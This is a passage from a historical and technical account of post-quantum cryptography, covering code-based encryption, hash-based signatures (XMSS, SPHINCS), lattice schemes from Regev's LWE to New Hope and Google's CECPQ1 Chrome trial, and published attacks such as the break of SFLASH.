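Even with a large enough key, a sender who encrypts the same message twice can expose it. The two ciphertexts contain the same codeword with different errors, so they differ exactly where one has an error and the other doesn't. With the original parameters, this happens in about 95 positions, by the figures in *Code based Cryptography* (2019). The remaining 929 or so should contain only two or three errors, where the sender happened to flip the same bit both times. An attacker who picks 524 of these positions will usually succeed within a few tries instead of 2^54. Designers avoid the problem by encrypting a fresh random string each time and hashing it into the key for a symmetric cipher.

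The decryption software can also leak secrets. A decoder may take longer for some errors than for others, or look up table entries at addresses that depend on the secret key. Another program on the same computer can detect which parts of memory the processor has recently used and recover the key from many such observations. Software is called constant-time if its running time and the memory addresses it uses don't depend on any secret. Constant-time software is usually slower.

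Bernstein, Chou and Schwabe (2013), in *McBits*, set out to break speed records for public-key cryptography with constant-time software. Their program decrypts in 60,493 processor cycles at 128 bits of security, or about 17 microseconds at 3.5 gigahertz. The speed comes mainly from better algorithms for the slow steps. The decoder locates errors by finding the roots of a polynomial, and it uses a version of the fast Fourier transform to evaluate the polynomial at all positions together. The program puts the bits into their secret order with a sorting network, which makes the same comparisons in the same sequence whatever the data are.

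The record figure is an average over many decryptions run in parallel, as Chou noted in *McBits revisited* (2018), which adapted the method to single ciphertexts. The average is a fair measure for a busy server, but a laptop decrypting one message waits longer. Even so, speed was no longer a reason to reject McEliece's system, and the remaining complaint was the size of the key.

Researchers had tried for years to shrink the public key by using codes with a repeating pattern. If every row of a table is the previous row shifted by one place, the first row is enough to describe the whole table. But the pattern can also help an attacker, and several compact versions had already failed. In *Cryptosystems based on MDPC codes*, a talk at NIST's April 2015 workshop, Sendrier and Tillich blamed the failures of compact Goppa codes on too much algebraic structure.

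In 2013 they and two colleagues, Rafael Misoczki and Paulo Barreto, had proposed codes with almost no algebra in them. Every code has parity checks, which are sets of positions that must contain an even number of ones. The secret is a collection of checks that each involve only 90 of about 9,600 positions. To decrypt a ciphertext, the owner finds which checks fail, flips the bits that appear in unusually many of them, and repeats until all the checks pass. The public key describes the same code through checks that each involve about a quarter of the positions and are useless for decoding.

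Engineers already used this method in telecommunications with low-density codes, whose checks are much sparser. Very sparse checks are unsafe as a secret because an attacker can find them by searching. Denser checks are harder to find but correct fewer errors, which would be a serious fault in a telephone network. *MDPC-McEliece* pointed out that encryption needs only enough errors to make the attack impractical, so a moderate density is acceptable. With shifted rows, the public key at 80 bits of security is 4,801 bits long, or about 600 bytes. Bernstein, Lange and Peters had needed 58 kilobytes for the same level.

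The designers showed that, under certain assumptions, breaking the scheme is as hard as a well-studied decoding problem. But flipping suspicious bits occasionally fails to remove all the errors. In 2016 Qian Guo and colleagues published an attack on every version with shifted rows, and *Variations of the McEliece Cryptosystem* (2016) interpreted it as a sign that the shifting itself weakens security. The attacker observes which ciphertexts fail to decrypt, since the failures depend on the secret checks. Designers can respond by using each key only once or by making failures extremely rare, though they then have to prove how rare the failures are. Goppa codes avoid this problem because their decoder always succeeds.

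### Signatures from a hash function

Hash-based signatures use functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse. To sign a single bit with a Lamport signature, the signer first picks two long random strings, one for 0 and one for 1, and publishes the hash of each. If the bit is 1, the signer then reveals the string for 1. Anyone can hash that string and compare the result with the published value, and nobody else could have produced the string without reversing the hash function.

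To sign a whole document, the signer first hashes it to a digest of, for example, 256 bits and prepares a pair of strings for each bit. If each string also has 256 bits, the public key takes up 16 kilobytes and the signature 8. In 1979, Robert Winternitz found a way to shorten the signature. The signer splits the digest into groups of four bits and, for each group, hashes a secret string as many times as the group's value, from 0 to 15. The verifier continues hashing up to the fifteenth step and compares the result with the public key. A forger could also continue hashing, turning a 5 into an 8, so the signer adds a checksum that falls whenever a value rises. To lower the checksum, the forger would have to reverse the hash function. With the checksum included, the signature has 67 strings and takes up about 2 kilobytes.

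Such a key can safely sign only one document. *Hash-based Digital Signature Schemes*, the chapter by Buchmann, Dahmen and Szydlo in the 2009 book, gives an example with four-bit digests. A signer uses the same Lamport key for the digests 1011 and 1110. Together, the two signatures reveal both strings for the second and fourth bits, so an attacker can also sign 1010 and 1111. With 256-bit digests, two signatures reveal both strings at about half of the positions, and a forger needs a document whose digest matches at the other 128. Finding one takes about 2^128 tries on an ordinary computer and about 2^64 steps on a quantum computer. A third signature reduces these figures to about 2^64 and 2^32.

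Merkle's tree makes one-time keys practical. To sign as many as eight documents, the signer prepares eight one-time keys, numbered 0 to 7, and hashes the public part of each. The signer then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating this to reduce the eight values to four, then two, then one. The last value, the root of the tree, is the single public key for all eight. A signature with key 3 contains the one-time signature, that key's public part and three other hashes: the one for key 2, the one that covers keys 0 and 1, and the one that covers keys 4 to 7. The verifier recomputes the root from these. Doubling the number of keys adds only one hash to each signature, so each signature from a tree for about a million documents includes 20 of these hashes.

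Buchmann and colleagues called hash-based signatures the most important candidates for post-quantum signatures because their security depends on so little. They argued that any signature scheme that condenses long documents into short signatures behaves like a hash function, since anyone who found two documents with the same signature could commit fraud. If secure signatures exist, then so do hash functions suitable for Merkle's tree. If somebody breaks the hash function, a user can also replace it and keep the rest of the design, whereas a fast algorithm for decoding Goppa codes would make McEliece's system insecure.

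### XMSS, SPHINCS and the problem of keeping count

*XMSS* (Buchmann, Dahmen and Hülsing, 2011), presented at PQCrypto 2011, describes a version of Merkle's scheme that relies on an even weaker assumption about the hash function. Earlier security proofs usually required that nobody can find any two inputs with the same hash. In XMSS the signer combines the values in the tree with random strings before hashing them, so the proof requires only that nobody can find a second input with the same hash as a given one. Finding such an input is much harder than finding any matching pair. For MD5, an old hash function, researchers can produce matching pairs in practice but have never found a second input to match a given one.

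The weaker requirement also allows shorter hashes. In the full version of the paper, Buchmann and Hülsing (2013) report signatures more than 25% smaller than those of the best earlier scheme with a similar proof. By their formula, a key that can sign about a million documents using 256-bit hashes produces signatures of 2,784 bytes. They measured speeds comparable to RSA's. XMSS can also erase the information needed to produce old one-time keys, so someone who steals the secret key can't forge signatures with earlier numbers.

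The signer must still record which one-time keys are used up, and ordinary computing practice makes this difficult. If an administrator restores a server from last week's backup, the server signs with the same one-time keys again. If a company copies its key to two machines to share the load, both start from the same one-time key. At NIST's workshop in April 2015, Bernstein and colleagues warned that copying a key to another computer and using it there breaks the whole system. Programmers would also have to rewrite existing software, which treats a signing key as a file that never changes. XMSS is therefore much better suited to a smartcard that holds the only copy of its key than to a web server.

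Oded Goldreich had proposed a way to sign without keeping a record of which one-time keys had been used. His scheme uses a tree so large that each possible digest has its own one-time key, and the signer computes keys from a short secret seed only when they are needed. With 256-bit hashes, however, such a signature exceeds a megabyte. The median software package in the Debian operating system was 80 kilobytes in 2014, so its signature would have been more than ten times the size of the package.

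*SPHINCS* (Bernstein, Hopwood and colleagues, 2015) reduced this to 41 kilobytes with two changes. The first was to use keys at the bottom of the tree that remain secure after signing a few documents each. One-time keys picked at random must come from an enormous supply, or two documents will eventually get the same one. Each bottom key in SPHINCS consists of 65,536 secret strings, and a document's digest determines which 32 of them the signer reveals. To forge a signature, an attacker needs a document whose 32 strings have all been revealed already. After six signatures with one key, at most 192 strings are known, and the chance that a given document fits is about 1 in 2^269.

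A supply of 2^60 of these keys is enough. The designers considered a signer who produces 2^50 signatures, which would take more than 30 years at a million per second. The chance that some key would have been used six times is then about 1 in 700, and even then a forger with a quantum computer would need about 2^134 steps.

The second change is to the shape of the tree. A single tree with 2^60 keys at the bottom is too large to build, so SPHINCS stacks twelve layers of small trees with 32 one-time keys each. A key in one layer signs the root of a tree in the layer below, and the keys in the lowest layer sign the bottom keys. Since a one-time key always signs the same value, reusing it reveals nothing new. Each signature requires generating only the twelve trees along one path, which contain 384 one-time keys in total. Goldreich's tree is effectively the same arrangement with the smallest possible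 trees, and it needs a one-time signature for every level. Larger trees reduce the number of these signatures but require more computation.

The twelve one-time signatures still account for 25,728 of the 41,000 bytes. The revealed strings and the hashes that authenticate them take up 13,312 bytes, the paths through the twelve trees 1,920, and the key's number and a random value the last 40. A four-core processor produced more than 200 signatures a second. The sizes below assume 256-bit hashes:

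| Scheme | Public key | Signature | Limit on use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamport | 16,384 bytes | 8,192 bytes | One document |
| XMSS, tree of height 20 | 1,760 bytes | 2,784 bytes | About a million documents, and the signer must keep count |
| SPHINCS-256 | 1,056 bytes | 41,000 bytes | About 2^50 documents, with no count |

Dropping the count therefore makes a signature about 15 times as large as with XMSS. An RSA signature with a 3,072-bit key takes up only 384 bytes, less than a hundredth of the SPHINCS figure. Whether this matters depends on the use. On a large software download nobody would notice 41 kilobytes, but on the median Debian package it adds half again to the size, and a secure web page usually involves several signatures. (SPHINCS later became the basis of a NIST standard, SLH-DSA.)

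McEliece's drawback is almost entirely the size of its public key. In a variant that Harald Niederreiter published in 1986, the sender transmits only enough information to identify the errors, which takes 194 bytes with the megabyte key. Someone who downloads a correspondent's key once and uses it for years therefore sends very little extra data per message. A web browser that uses a fresh key for each connection would have to transfer a megabyte every time, when the average web page in 2015 was only 1.8 megabytes.

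## Lattice-based encryption, from a hardness proof to a browser trial

Lattice-based encryption can work with keys of a kilobyte or two, small enough for a web browser to send a new one with every connection. In 2006 cryptographers had much less experience attacking it than attacking McEliece's system, but they had a new theorem about its security. Ten years later Google tested a lattice-based key exchange in its Chrome browser.

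### Lattices and learning with errors

A lattice is an infinite, regular grid of points. In the plane, two vectors are enough to generate one. Its points are all the sums of whole-number multiples of those vectors, including zero and negative multiples. The vectors (4, 9) and (5, 13) generate the same lattice as the much shorter vectors (2, 1) and (−1, 3). To find the shortest nonzero vector, (2, 1), someone who has only the long pair must discover that it equals three times (4, 9) minus twice (5, 13).

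The shortest-vector problem is easy in two dimensions, but every known method of solving it becomes impractically slow in several hundred. Fast algorithms can find fairly short vectors, though the best guarantee for them allows a vector longer than the shortest one by a factor that grows almost exponentially with the dimension.

Much of lattice-based encryption relies on a related problem called learning with errors (LWE). The secret s is a list of n numbers. An attacker sees many pairs (a, b), in which a is a random list of n numbers and

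b = a · s + e (mod q).

The product a · s is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two lists, e is a small random error, and "mod q" means taking the remainder after division by q. The attacker has to find s.

Suppose that q is 23 and the secret s is (3, 5). For a = (4, 1), the product is 4 × 3 + 1 × 5 = 17, and an error of 1 makes b = 18. For a = (2, 7), the product is 41, which leaves a remainder of 18 when divided by q, and an error of 1 makes b = 19. Anyone could find s from the two equations with school algebra if there were no errors, but with the errors the same algebra gives (5, 21). More equations don't help, because the method works by adding and subtracting equations, and the errors accumulate until they hide the answer.

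Anyone can work out a lattice from the lists a. The correct right-hand sides, here 17 and 18, are the coordinates of a point in that lattice, and the published values, 18 and 19, are those of a point close by. With many more equations than unknowns, finding s amounts to finding the lattice point nearest the published one. Finding s also resembles the attacker's task in McEliece's system, with numbers up to q − 1 in place of bits.

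### What Regev proved, and what he left open

Oded Regev introduced the learning with errors (LWE) problem in 2005, along with an encryption scheme based on it and a theorem about how hard the scheme is to break. Encryption keys are random, so random instances of the underlying problem have to be hard. But a problem can have some very hard instances while most are easy. For example, a large random number usually has small factors, which is why RSA uses products of two large primes.

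*On Lattices, Learning with Errors, Random Linear Codes, and Cryptography* (Regev, 2024), the current version of that paper, shows how to turn a fast algorithm for random LWE problems with n unknowns and errors of typical size above 2√n into a fast quantum algorithm that estimates the length of the shortest vector in any n-dimensional lattice. The estimate is within a factor of roughly n/α, where α is the typical error divided by q. So if no fast quantum algorithm can do this for every lattice, no fast algorithm can solve these random LWE problems either. Theorists call this a reduction from the worst case to the average case.

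The proof needs a quantum computer at only one step. At that step, the LWE algorithm helps to find the lattice point nearest to a given point, provided that the two are very close together. This ability seems useless to an ordinary computer, because the only apparent way to produce a suitable point is to shift a lattice point slightly, and whoever does that already knows the answer. A quantum computer can use the ability to erase the original lattice point from its memory reversibly, which leaves a quantum state that helps to find shorter vectors.

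In 2009 Chris Peikert found a proof without the quantum step, but it required either an enormous q or a less standard lattice problem. Peikert, Regev and three colleagues removed the need for such a large q in *Classical Hardness of Learning with Errors* (2013). The quantum step was never a serious drawback for post-quantum cryptography, since the lattice problems have to resist quantum computers anyway.

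Regev wrote that the only evidence for lattice problems resisting quantum computers was that no one had found a quantum algorithm that beats the classical ones. He added in a footnote that, if forced to guess, he would guess that no fast quantum algorithm for these problems exists.

His theorem also gives no key sizes. It describes how the difficulty grows as n increases, but not which n provides 128 bits of security. For his encryption scheme, the factor in the estimate is about n^1.5, ignoring smaller terms, or 4,096 when n is 256. To choose parameters, a designer still needs to know how much computation the best attack needs at a particular n. Peter Schwabe, who later helped design several lattice schemes, lists such decisions in *Some lessons learned from NIST PQC* (Schwabe, 2025).

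### Encrypting one bit

The public key in Regev's scheme is a list of LWE samples, and the private key is s. With the two samples above, encryption and decryption go as follows:

1. The sender picks some of the samples at random, in this case both, and adds them. The lists add up to (6, 8). The right-hand sides add up to 37, which leaves 14.
2. To send a 0, the sender transmits (6, 8; 14). To send a 1, the sender first adds 11, which is half of 23 rounded down, to the last number. This gives 25, which leaves 2, so the ciphertext is (6, 8; 2).
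3. The owner computes 6 × 3 + 8 × 5 = 58, which leaves 12, and subtracts it from the last number. The result is 14 − 12 = 2 for the first ciphertext and 2 − 12 = −10, or 13, for the second.
4. The 2 is close to 0, so the bit was 0. The 13 is close to 11, so the bit was 1.

The difference of 2 in both cases is the sum of the two errors. Decryption works as long as this sum stays below about a quarter of q, so in the example it can be as large as 5.

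Regev's security argument first supposes that the key is made of completely random numbers. The sum of a random selection from a long enough list of such numbers is almost perfectly random, so it would hide the bit. An attacker who can tell an encrypted 0 from an encrypted 1 under a real key can therefore tell LWE samples from random numbers, which Regev proved is as hard as finding s.

The scheme was bulky, though. His formulas require at least 4,112 samples for a secret of 256 numbers modulo 65,537. The public key is then about 2.1 megabytes, and each bit of the message encrypts to more than 500 bytes. If all users share the same lists a, each key shrinks to about 8 kilobytes. The scheme was still a large improvement, because the keys of earlier lattice schemes with comparable proofs grew with the fourth power of n instead of the square. In 2008 Peikert, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Brent Waters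 modified the scheme so that a ciphertext is only a constant factor longer than its message.

### Why theorists took up lattices

Anyone can add two of these ciphertexts without knowing the secret. The encrypted 0 and the encrypted 1 add up to (12, 16; 16). The owner computes 12 × 3 + 16 × 5 = 116, which leaves 1 after division by 23, and subtracts that 1 from 16 to get 15. This is closer to 11 than to 23, so it stands for 1, the sum of the two bits. But the error has grown from 2 to 4. Adding a third such ciphertext would raise it to 6, and the owner could then read the wrong bit.

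Fully homomorphic encryption allows both addition and multiplication on encrypted data, and so any computation. A company could then process a customer's encrypted records without decrypting them. Multiplying ciphertexts makes their errors grow much faster than adding does, and for decades nobody knew how to control this growth. Craig Gentry published the first solution in 2009, using lattices. His method refreshes a ciphertext by running the decryption procedure on encrypted data, which produces a new ciphertext with a smaller error.

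Nobody knew how to do this with RSA or elliptic curves. Koblitz and Menezes say cryptographers were studying lattices so intensively in 2015 partly because of homomorphic encryption and code obfuscation, which makes a program unreadable but still able to run. LWE had also yielded identity-based encryption, in which a person's e-mail address can serve as the public key. People working on these subjects wanted new capabilities and did not need to worry about quantum computers.

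Their work still helped post-quantum cryptography. In 2014, researchers designing a lattice-based key exchange for the web checked its parameters with a method from a paper that compared two homomorphic encryption schemes. No comparable outside demand drew people to hash-based signatures or McEliece's system. For anyone preparing for quantum computers, the growth of the lattice family was therefore partly luck.

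### NTRU and the savings from structure

NTRU, which dates from 1998, was already compact enough for practical use. Its keys are polynomials with several hundred coefficients, but single numbers are enough to show the principle. Working modulo 101, the owner picks two small secret numbers, f = 4 and g = 2, and publishes h = 3g/f. Dividing by 4 modulo 101 means multiplying by 76, because 4 × 76 leaves a remainder of 1, so h is 52. To send the message 1, a sender picks a small random number, say 2, and computes 2 × 52 + 1 = 105, which is 4 modulo 101. The owner multiplies this by f and gets 16. Because all the secret numbers are small, 3 × 2 × g + f × 1 stays below 101, so it equals 16 exactly. Dividing 16 by 3 removes the random part and leaves a remainder of 1, the message.

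With single numbers, an attacker can try all the small values of f. With polynomials, finding f and g means finding an unusually short vector in a lattice of more than a thousand dimensions. The standards bodies IEEE and ANSI both included NTRU in standards, IEEE in 2008 and ANSI in 2010 for the financial industry. Koblitz and Menezes called it the most mature lattice-based encryption scheme. However, it had no proof like Regev's, and attackers had broken earlier versions of it, as well as signature schemes built on the same idea.

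In 2010 Vadim Lyubashevsky, Peikert and Regev combined the two approaches in a problem called ring-LWE. It replaces the lists of numbers in LWE with polynomials and treats x^n as −1. With n = 2, the polynomial 4 + x times the secret 3 + 5x is 12 + 23x + 5x². Since x² counts as −1, this equals 7 + 23x, which is 7 modulo 23. The single polynomial 4 + x replaces two lists, (4, −1) and (1, 4), whose products with (3, 5) are 7 and 23.

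In general, n numbers now provide n equations, whereas plain LWE needs n² numbers. With 1,024 unknowns and 14-bit numbers, that is 1,792 bytes instead of 1.8 megabytes. Computers can also multiply long polynomials quickly with a version of the fast Fourier transform. A theorem like Regev's still applies, but only to ideal lattices, which have the same kind of symmetry as the polynomials. Compact versions of McEliece's system get their small keys from a similar repetition, and attackers had broken several of them.

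### A key exchange for the web

Transport Layer Security (TLS) is the protocol that encrypts web connections. At the start of each connection, the browser and the server usually run an elliptic-curve key exchange. Bos, Costello and colleagues (2014), in *Post-quantum key exchange for the TLS protocol*, replaced it with one based on ring-LWE. To prove the server's identity, they kept ordinary RSA or elliptic-curve signatures, which were less urgent to replace. A website could therefore keep using its existing certificate.

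Single numbers can again stand in for the polynomials. Let q be 101, and let a = 37 be public. The server picks a small secret, 2, and sends 37 × 2 plus an error of 1, which is 75. The browser picks the secret 3 and an error of −1. It computes 37 × 3 − 1 = 110 and sends 9, the remainder after dividing by 101. The server multiplies 9 by its secret and gets 18. The browser multiplies 75 by its secret and gets 225, which leaves a remainder of 23. Both results are close to 20, the remainder of 37 × 2 × 3 = 222.

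Both sides round their nearly equal numbers to get identical bits, for example to 0 for the lower half of the range and to 1 for the upper half. Numbers near a boundary could round differently, so the browser also sends one extra bit for each coefficient to guide the rounding. Someone who sees only this extra bit learns nothing about the rounded one. Jintai Ding, who had spoken on multivariate schemes at Leuven, described such an exchange in 2012, and Peikert presented an improved version at the 2014 conference in Waterloo.

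Bos and colleagues turned Peikert's version into working software, with polynomials of 1,024 coefficients and q = 2^32 − 1. They built it into OpenSSL, a widely used TLS library, and ran an Apache web server with it. The key exchange took the server 2.1 milliseconds of computation, compared with 1.4 for an elliptic-curve exchange. When the server delivered 10-kilobyte pages and signed with elliptic curves, it handled 495 connections a second instead of 630, a loss of 21%. With RSA signatures, the loss was only about 8%, because RSA signing is so slow that it accounts for most of the computation.

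Message size was the larger drawback. The opening exchange of a connection grew from 1,278 bytes to 9,469, and setting up a connection on a local network took 46 milliseconds instead of 6. The designers suggested that the larger messages might explain the delay. Bos and colleagues also submitted their paper to NIST's workshop in April 2015, so the agency had measurements from a real web server more than a year before its call for algorithms.

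### New Hope

In November 2015 a second group, Alkim, Ducas and colleagues, published a much better version called New Hope in *Post-quantum key exchange*. They kept the 1,024 coefficients but reduced q from 2^32 − 1 to 12,289, so each number takes up 14 bits instead of 32. The earlier designers had chosen a large q to make sure both sides would always get the same key, but the new analysis showed that they had been far too cautious. A smaller q also improves security, because the errors are larger relative to q.

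New Hope also changed how the errors were generated. Bos and colleagues had drawn them from a very accurate bell curve, using a table of 192-bit numbers. To avoid leaking secrets through timing, their program read the whole table for every coefficient. Producing one polynomial took about a million processor cycles, three times as long as multiplying two polynomials. In the final version of New Hope, described by Alkim and colleagues in 2017, the program adds up 16 random bits and subtracts 16 others for each coefficient, which takes about 33,000 cycles per polynomial. The result only approximates a bell curve, but the designers proved that the difference can hardly affect security.

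The table compares the two schemes. Both sets of timings are for portable software on the same Intel processor:

| | Bos and colleagues | New Hope |
|---|---|---|
| Message from the server | 4,096 bytes | 1,824 bytes |
| Message from the browser | 4,224 bytes | 2,048 bytes |
| Server's computation | 2,960,000 cycles | 345,000 cycles |
| Browser's computation | 3,996,000 cycles | 385,000 cycles |

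A version of New Hope tuned for Intel processors needed about 110,000 cycles on each side, or roughly 32 microseconds, which is about as fast as good elliptic-curve software.

New Hope also removed a risk in the public polynomial *a*. Bos and colleagues had generated it once, for everyone to use. If a dishonest authority made it by dividing one small polynomial by another, as in NTRU, the authority could recover every user's secret. Even if *a* was generated honestly, an attacker could spend a year of computation on that one polynomial and then read everybody's traffic. In 2015 researchers had described Logjam, an attack of this kind on Diffie–Hellman that worked because many servers used the same prime. In New Hope the server picks a fresh 32-byte seed for each connection, and both sides expand it into *a*.

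The designers warned against using the same key pair for many connections, as some TLS servers do to save time. Microsoft's library kept one for two hours. Reuse is harmless with Diffie–Hellman but would be "disastrous" with New Hope or its predecessor, because an attacker could send specially prepared messages and work out the secret from the server's reactions.

### Doubts about parameters, structure and patents

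Nobody could say very precisely how secure these schemes were. The main attack, called BKZ, improves a lattice's description one block at a time, solving the shortest-vector problem in a smaller dimension b within each block. Alkim and colleagues calculated that b = 296 is enough to break the parameters of Bos and colleagues, while New Hope requires more than 960. They counted only the steps needed to solve a single block, which underestimates the work an attack requires. The best known method for solving a block takes about 2^(0.292b) steps on an ordinary computer and 2^(0.265b) on a quantum computer.

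By this count the earlier scheme has 86 bits of security against ordinary computers and 78 against quantum ones. Bos and colleagues had put the best ordinary attack at 2^164 steps, and the best quantum attack at 2^82 if quantum computers gain as much as they do in a simple search. The two teams' estimates for ordinary computers differed by 78 bits for the same parameters, mostly because they chose to count different things. Alkim and colleagues stressed that they did not know of an attack that needed so little computation. But attacks were also improving. The figure of 0.292 had been 0.415 in earlier versions of the method, and for b = 296 that change alone lowers the estimate by 36 bits.

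New Hope's designers dealt with the uncertainty by leaving a very large margin. They estimated the scheme's security at 281 bits against ordinary computers and 255 against quantum ones, when it needed 128. They also described a version with 512 coefficients, named JarJar, which they estimated at 131 bits against ordinary computers but only 118 against quantum ones. They advised against using JarJar until researchers understood attacks on lattices better.

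The extra structure was another reason for the margin. The best attacks on ring-LWE at the time treated it as plain LWE. An attack that exploited the ring's symmetry might cut the dimension in half, and Alkim and colleagues wanted New Hope to remain secure even then. Such attacks already existed for some NTRU lattices and for the special class of ideal lattices used in Soliloquy, a scheme that the British agency GCHQ had designed and abandoned. There were serious obstacles to extending them to ring-LWE, but nobody had proved it impossible.

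*Frodo* (Bos, Costello and colleagues, 2016) avoided the problem by going back to plain LWE, but its messages were much larger. Google later estimated, in ImperialViolet's *Post-quantum confidentiality for TLS* (2018), that messages of about 10,000 bytes would add 71% to the median time for a new connection from a desktop computer. A browser maker therefore had a strong reason to accept the ring structure.

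The proofs were a limited safeguard. They ruled out a basic flaw in the design, an assurance NTRU could not offer, but a proof covers only the exact scheme it describes, and engineers like to change details. Schwabe recalls that the first version of Kyber, the scheme that became NIST's standard ML-KEM, rounded its public keys to save space, so the proof from LWE no longer applied. The designers had to correct this later.

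Patents also influenced the choice. At 128 bits of security, NTRU keys were about 600 bytes and took 1 millisecond to generate, making NTRU more compact and somewhat faster than the scheme of Bos and colleagues. But patents restricted NTRU's use in software not licensed under the GPL, an open-source licence, whereas Bos and colleagues knew of no patents on ring-LWE. New Hope then also overtook NTRU on speed for key exchanges that need new keys for each connection, because generating an NTRU key took about ten times as long as a whole New Hope exchange.

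### The trial in Chrome

Google's engineers chose New Hope in December 2015, a month after its designers first published it. They announced the trial on 7 July 2016, before Alkim and colleagues presented the paper at the USENIX Security conference that August. Relying on such a new scheme alone would have been reckless. The trial, which Google named CECPQ1, ran New Hope together with X25519, an elliptic-curve exchange, and combined the two results into one key, so an attacker would have to break both.

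Google's *Experimenting with Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2016) conceded that even an ordinary computer might be able to break New Hope, in which case users would be no worse off than before. The trial covered a small fraction of the connections between desktop versions of Chrome and Google's own servers. Since Google controlled both ends, it didn't need anyone's agreement to start or stop the trial. The Tor Project (2016), which runs an anonymity network, drafted a proposal for the same combination of New Hope and conventional key exchange but has since marked it obsolete.

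Google wanted to draw cryptanalysts' attention to ring-LWE and to find out whether the larger messages would cause trouble. Many companies and network operators have equipment that inspects passing traffic and may block anything unfamiliar. Such faults can take years to fix, and a test on a laboratory network would not reveal them.

Adam Langley, a Google engineer, reported the results that November in *CECPQ1 results* (2016), a post on his blog ImperialViolet. Nobody had reported any problems. The median connection took one millisecond longer, but the slowest 5% took 20 milliseconds longer and the slowest 1% took 150 milliseconds longer. Since New Hope needs so little computation, he attributed the delays entirely to message size. These delays add up for people with slow connections, because loading a web page often means opening several connections in turn.

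Langley concluded that Google could deploy New Hope quickly if needed, at least in TLS 1.2, the version in use at the time. The trial did not cover its successor, TLS 1.3, and it tested only key exchange, so it provided no evidence about post-quantum signatures. Google then removed CECPQ1 from Chrome because it did not want its own choice to become a standard by default and thought a permanent replacement should come from a wider group.

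He found it much harder to judge whether the trial had attracted cryptanalysts. His best sign was a recent paper describing a quantum attack on a fundamental lattice problem. The paper contained an error and was soon withdrawn, but he took it as evidence that capable people were testing the new foundations.

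## How public attacks removed weak candidates

Google wanted cryptanalysts to study ring-LWE because nobody can prove outright that a public-key scheme is secure. A proof like Regev's shows that a scheme is secure if a certain mathematical problem is hard, but nobody has proved that the problem is hard. Chen and colleagues pointed out that people trust even RSA and elliptic curves only because they know of no practical attack. A scheme therefore becomes more credible each time capable people try and fail to break it.

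Cryptanalysts can find weaknesses in post-quantum candidates without a quantum computer. They broke several candidates using a single PC, and they can also work out a quantum attack on paper, as Shor did.

Elliptic curves had gone through the same process. In 1990 researchers found that discrete logarithms are much easier on supersingular curves, and in 1997 a very fast attack on another rare class became public. Koblitz and Menezes note that both classes are easy to recognize and avoid. Members of standards bodies still worried that there might be other weak classes, so one committee added randomly generated curves, which are unlikely to share a special weakness.

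### Multivariate schemes and SFLASH

In a multivariate signature scheme, the signer publishes a set of quadratic formulas in several unknowns. To sign a document, the signer finds values for which the formulas produce the document's digest, and anyone can check the signature by substituting those values into the formulas. Solving such equations is hard in general, so the signer starts with a system that is easy to solve and disguises it.

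For a toy version modulo 7, the owner starts with the formulas u and v + u². These are easy to solve, since the first gives u and the second then gives v. The owner disguises the inputs by setting u = x + 2y and v = 3x + y. To disguise the outputs, the owner publishes the sum of the two formulas, and the first plus twice the second. Written out, the public key is:

```
x² + 4xy + 4y² + 4x + 3y
2x² + xy + y² + 4y
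```

To sign the digest (3, 5), the owner works backwards:

1. The difference between 5 and 3 is the value of v + u², which is therefore 2. Subtracting it from 3 gives u = 1, and so v = 1.
2. The equations x + 2y = 1 and 3x + y = 1 have the solution x = 3, y = 6. This is the signature.

A verifier substitutes 3 and 6 into the public formulas and gets 255 and 96, which leave remainders of 3 and 5.

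This disguise is weak. If a forger subtracts twice the first formula from the second, all the squares and products vanish, leaving a linear equation that makes the rest easy to solve. Real schemes have dozens of formulas and better disguises, but many attacks on them also rely on finding hidden linear equations.

Matsumoto and Imai's C\* scheme, published in 1988, treats the list of unknowns as one element of a large number system and raises it to a fixed power, chosen so that the result is quadratic in the individual unknowns. Anyone can reverse the power, so the only secrets are two mixing steps. In 1995 Jacques Patarin broke C\* by finding relations between inputs and outputs that become linear equations in the input once the output is known.

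Patarin and his colleagues repaired the scheme by deleting some of the public formulas, an idea they took from Adi Shamir. The repaired scheme is unsuitable for encryption but works for signatures, because the signer can pick random values for the missing outputs. Their 2001 version, SFLASH, has 37 seven-bit unknowns and keeps 26 of the 37 public formulas. The European project NESSIE, which evaluated cryptographic algorithms, selected it in 2003 as one of three recommended signature schemes and as the best known choice for cheap smartcards.

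Four years later, Shamir helped to break SFLASH. The attack, which he, Dubois, Fouque and colleagues published in *Practical Cryptanalysis of SFLASH*, used only the public key. They compared the output for a sum of two inputs with the outputs for each input alone. For an ordinary square, (a + x)² − a² − x² is 2ax, so the comparison turns a square into a product. In SFLASH, it produces an expression that changes in a recognizable way when the inputs are multiplied by a constant in the hidden number system. The attackers could search for transformations of the inputs that produce this change.

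A linear transformation of 37 numbers has 1,369 coefficients. Each public formula that the attackers tested gave them 640 linear conditions on these coefficients, which quickly eliminated the useless transformations. The useful ones, the hidden multiplications, form a 37-dimensional family, and each test reduced it by only 11 dimensions. The attackers therefore expected a four-dimensional family to remain after three tests, and their experiments confirmed this. Applying one of the remaining multiplications to the inputs of the 26 public formulas produced 26 new formulas, enough to replace the 11 missing ones and use Patarin's old attack.

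Preparing the attack on SFLASH took about 92 seconds per public key on a 2-gigahertz PC, and each forgery after that took half a second. For a more cautious version with 67 unknowns, which SFLASH's designers had also offered, preparation took an hour and each forgery two seconds. Even deleting nearly half the formulas, far more than the designers did, raised the preparation time only to about ten hours.

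Another multivariate scheme, the encryption system MFE, was broken within a few months. Its designers presented it at the 2006 RSA conference, and Jintai Ding described an attack at the Leuven workshop that May. Ding, Hu and colleagues (2006) reported in *High Order Linearization Equation (HOLE) Attack on Multivariate Public Key Cryptosystems* that an attacker needs fewer than 2^52 steps of preparation for each key, or under two months at a billion steps a second. Decrypting a message then takes about 2^23 operations, well under a second on a PC. The method extends Patarin's by using relations that are quadratic in the ciphertext but still linear in the message.

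Dubois and colleagues advised against using multivariate schemes for anything critical, because new attacks on them appeared regularly. They could not extend their attack to HFE, the multivariate scheme that the Leuven organizers had listed as conjecturally safe, because HFE lacks the property the attack exploited. Designers therefore had some reason to keep working on the family, although Rainbow, a later multivariate signature scheme, was broken in 2022.

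### How NTRUSign leaked its key

Lattice signatures failed for a different reason. The designers of NTRU and two colleagues published one such scheme, NTRUSign, in 2003. The signer hashes a document to a point and looks for a nearby lattice point. Short vectors that generate the lattice make this easy, so the signer keeps them secret and publishes long vectors that generate the same lattice.

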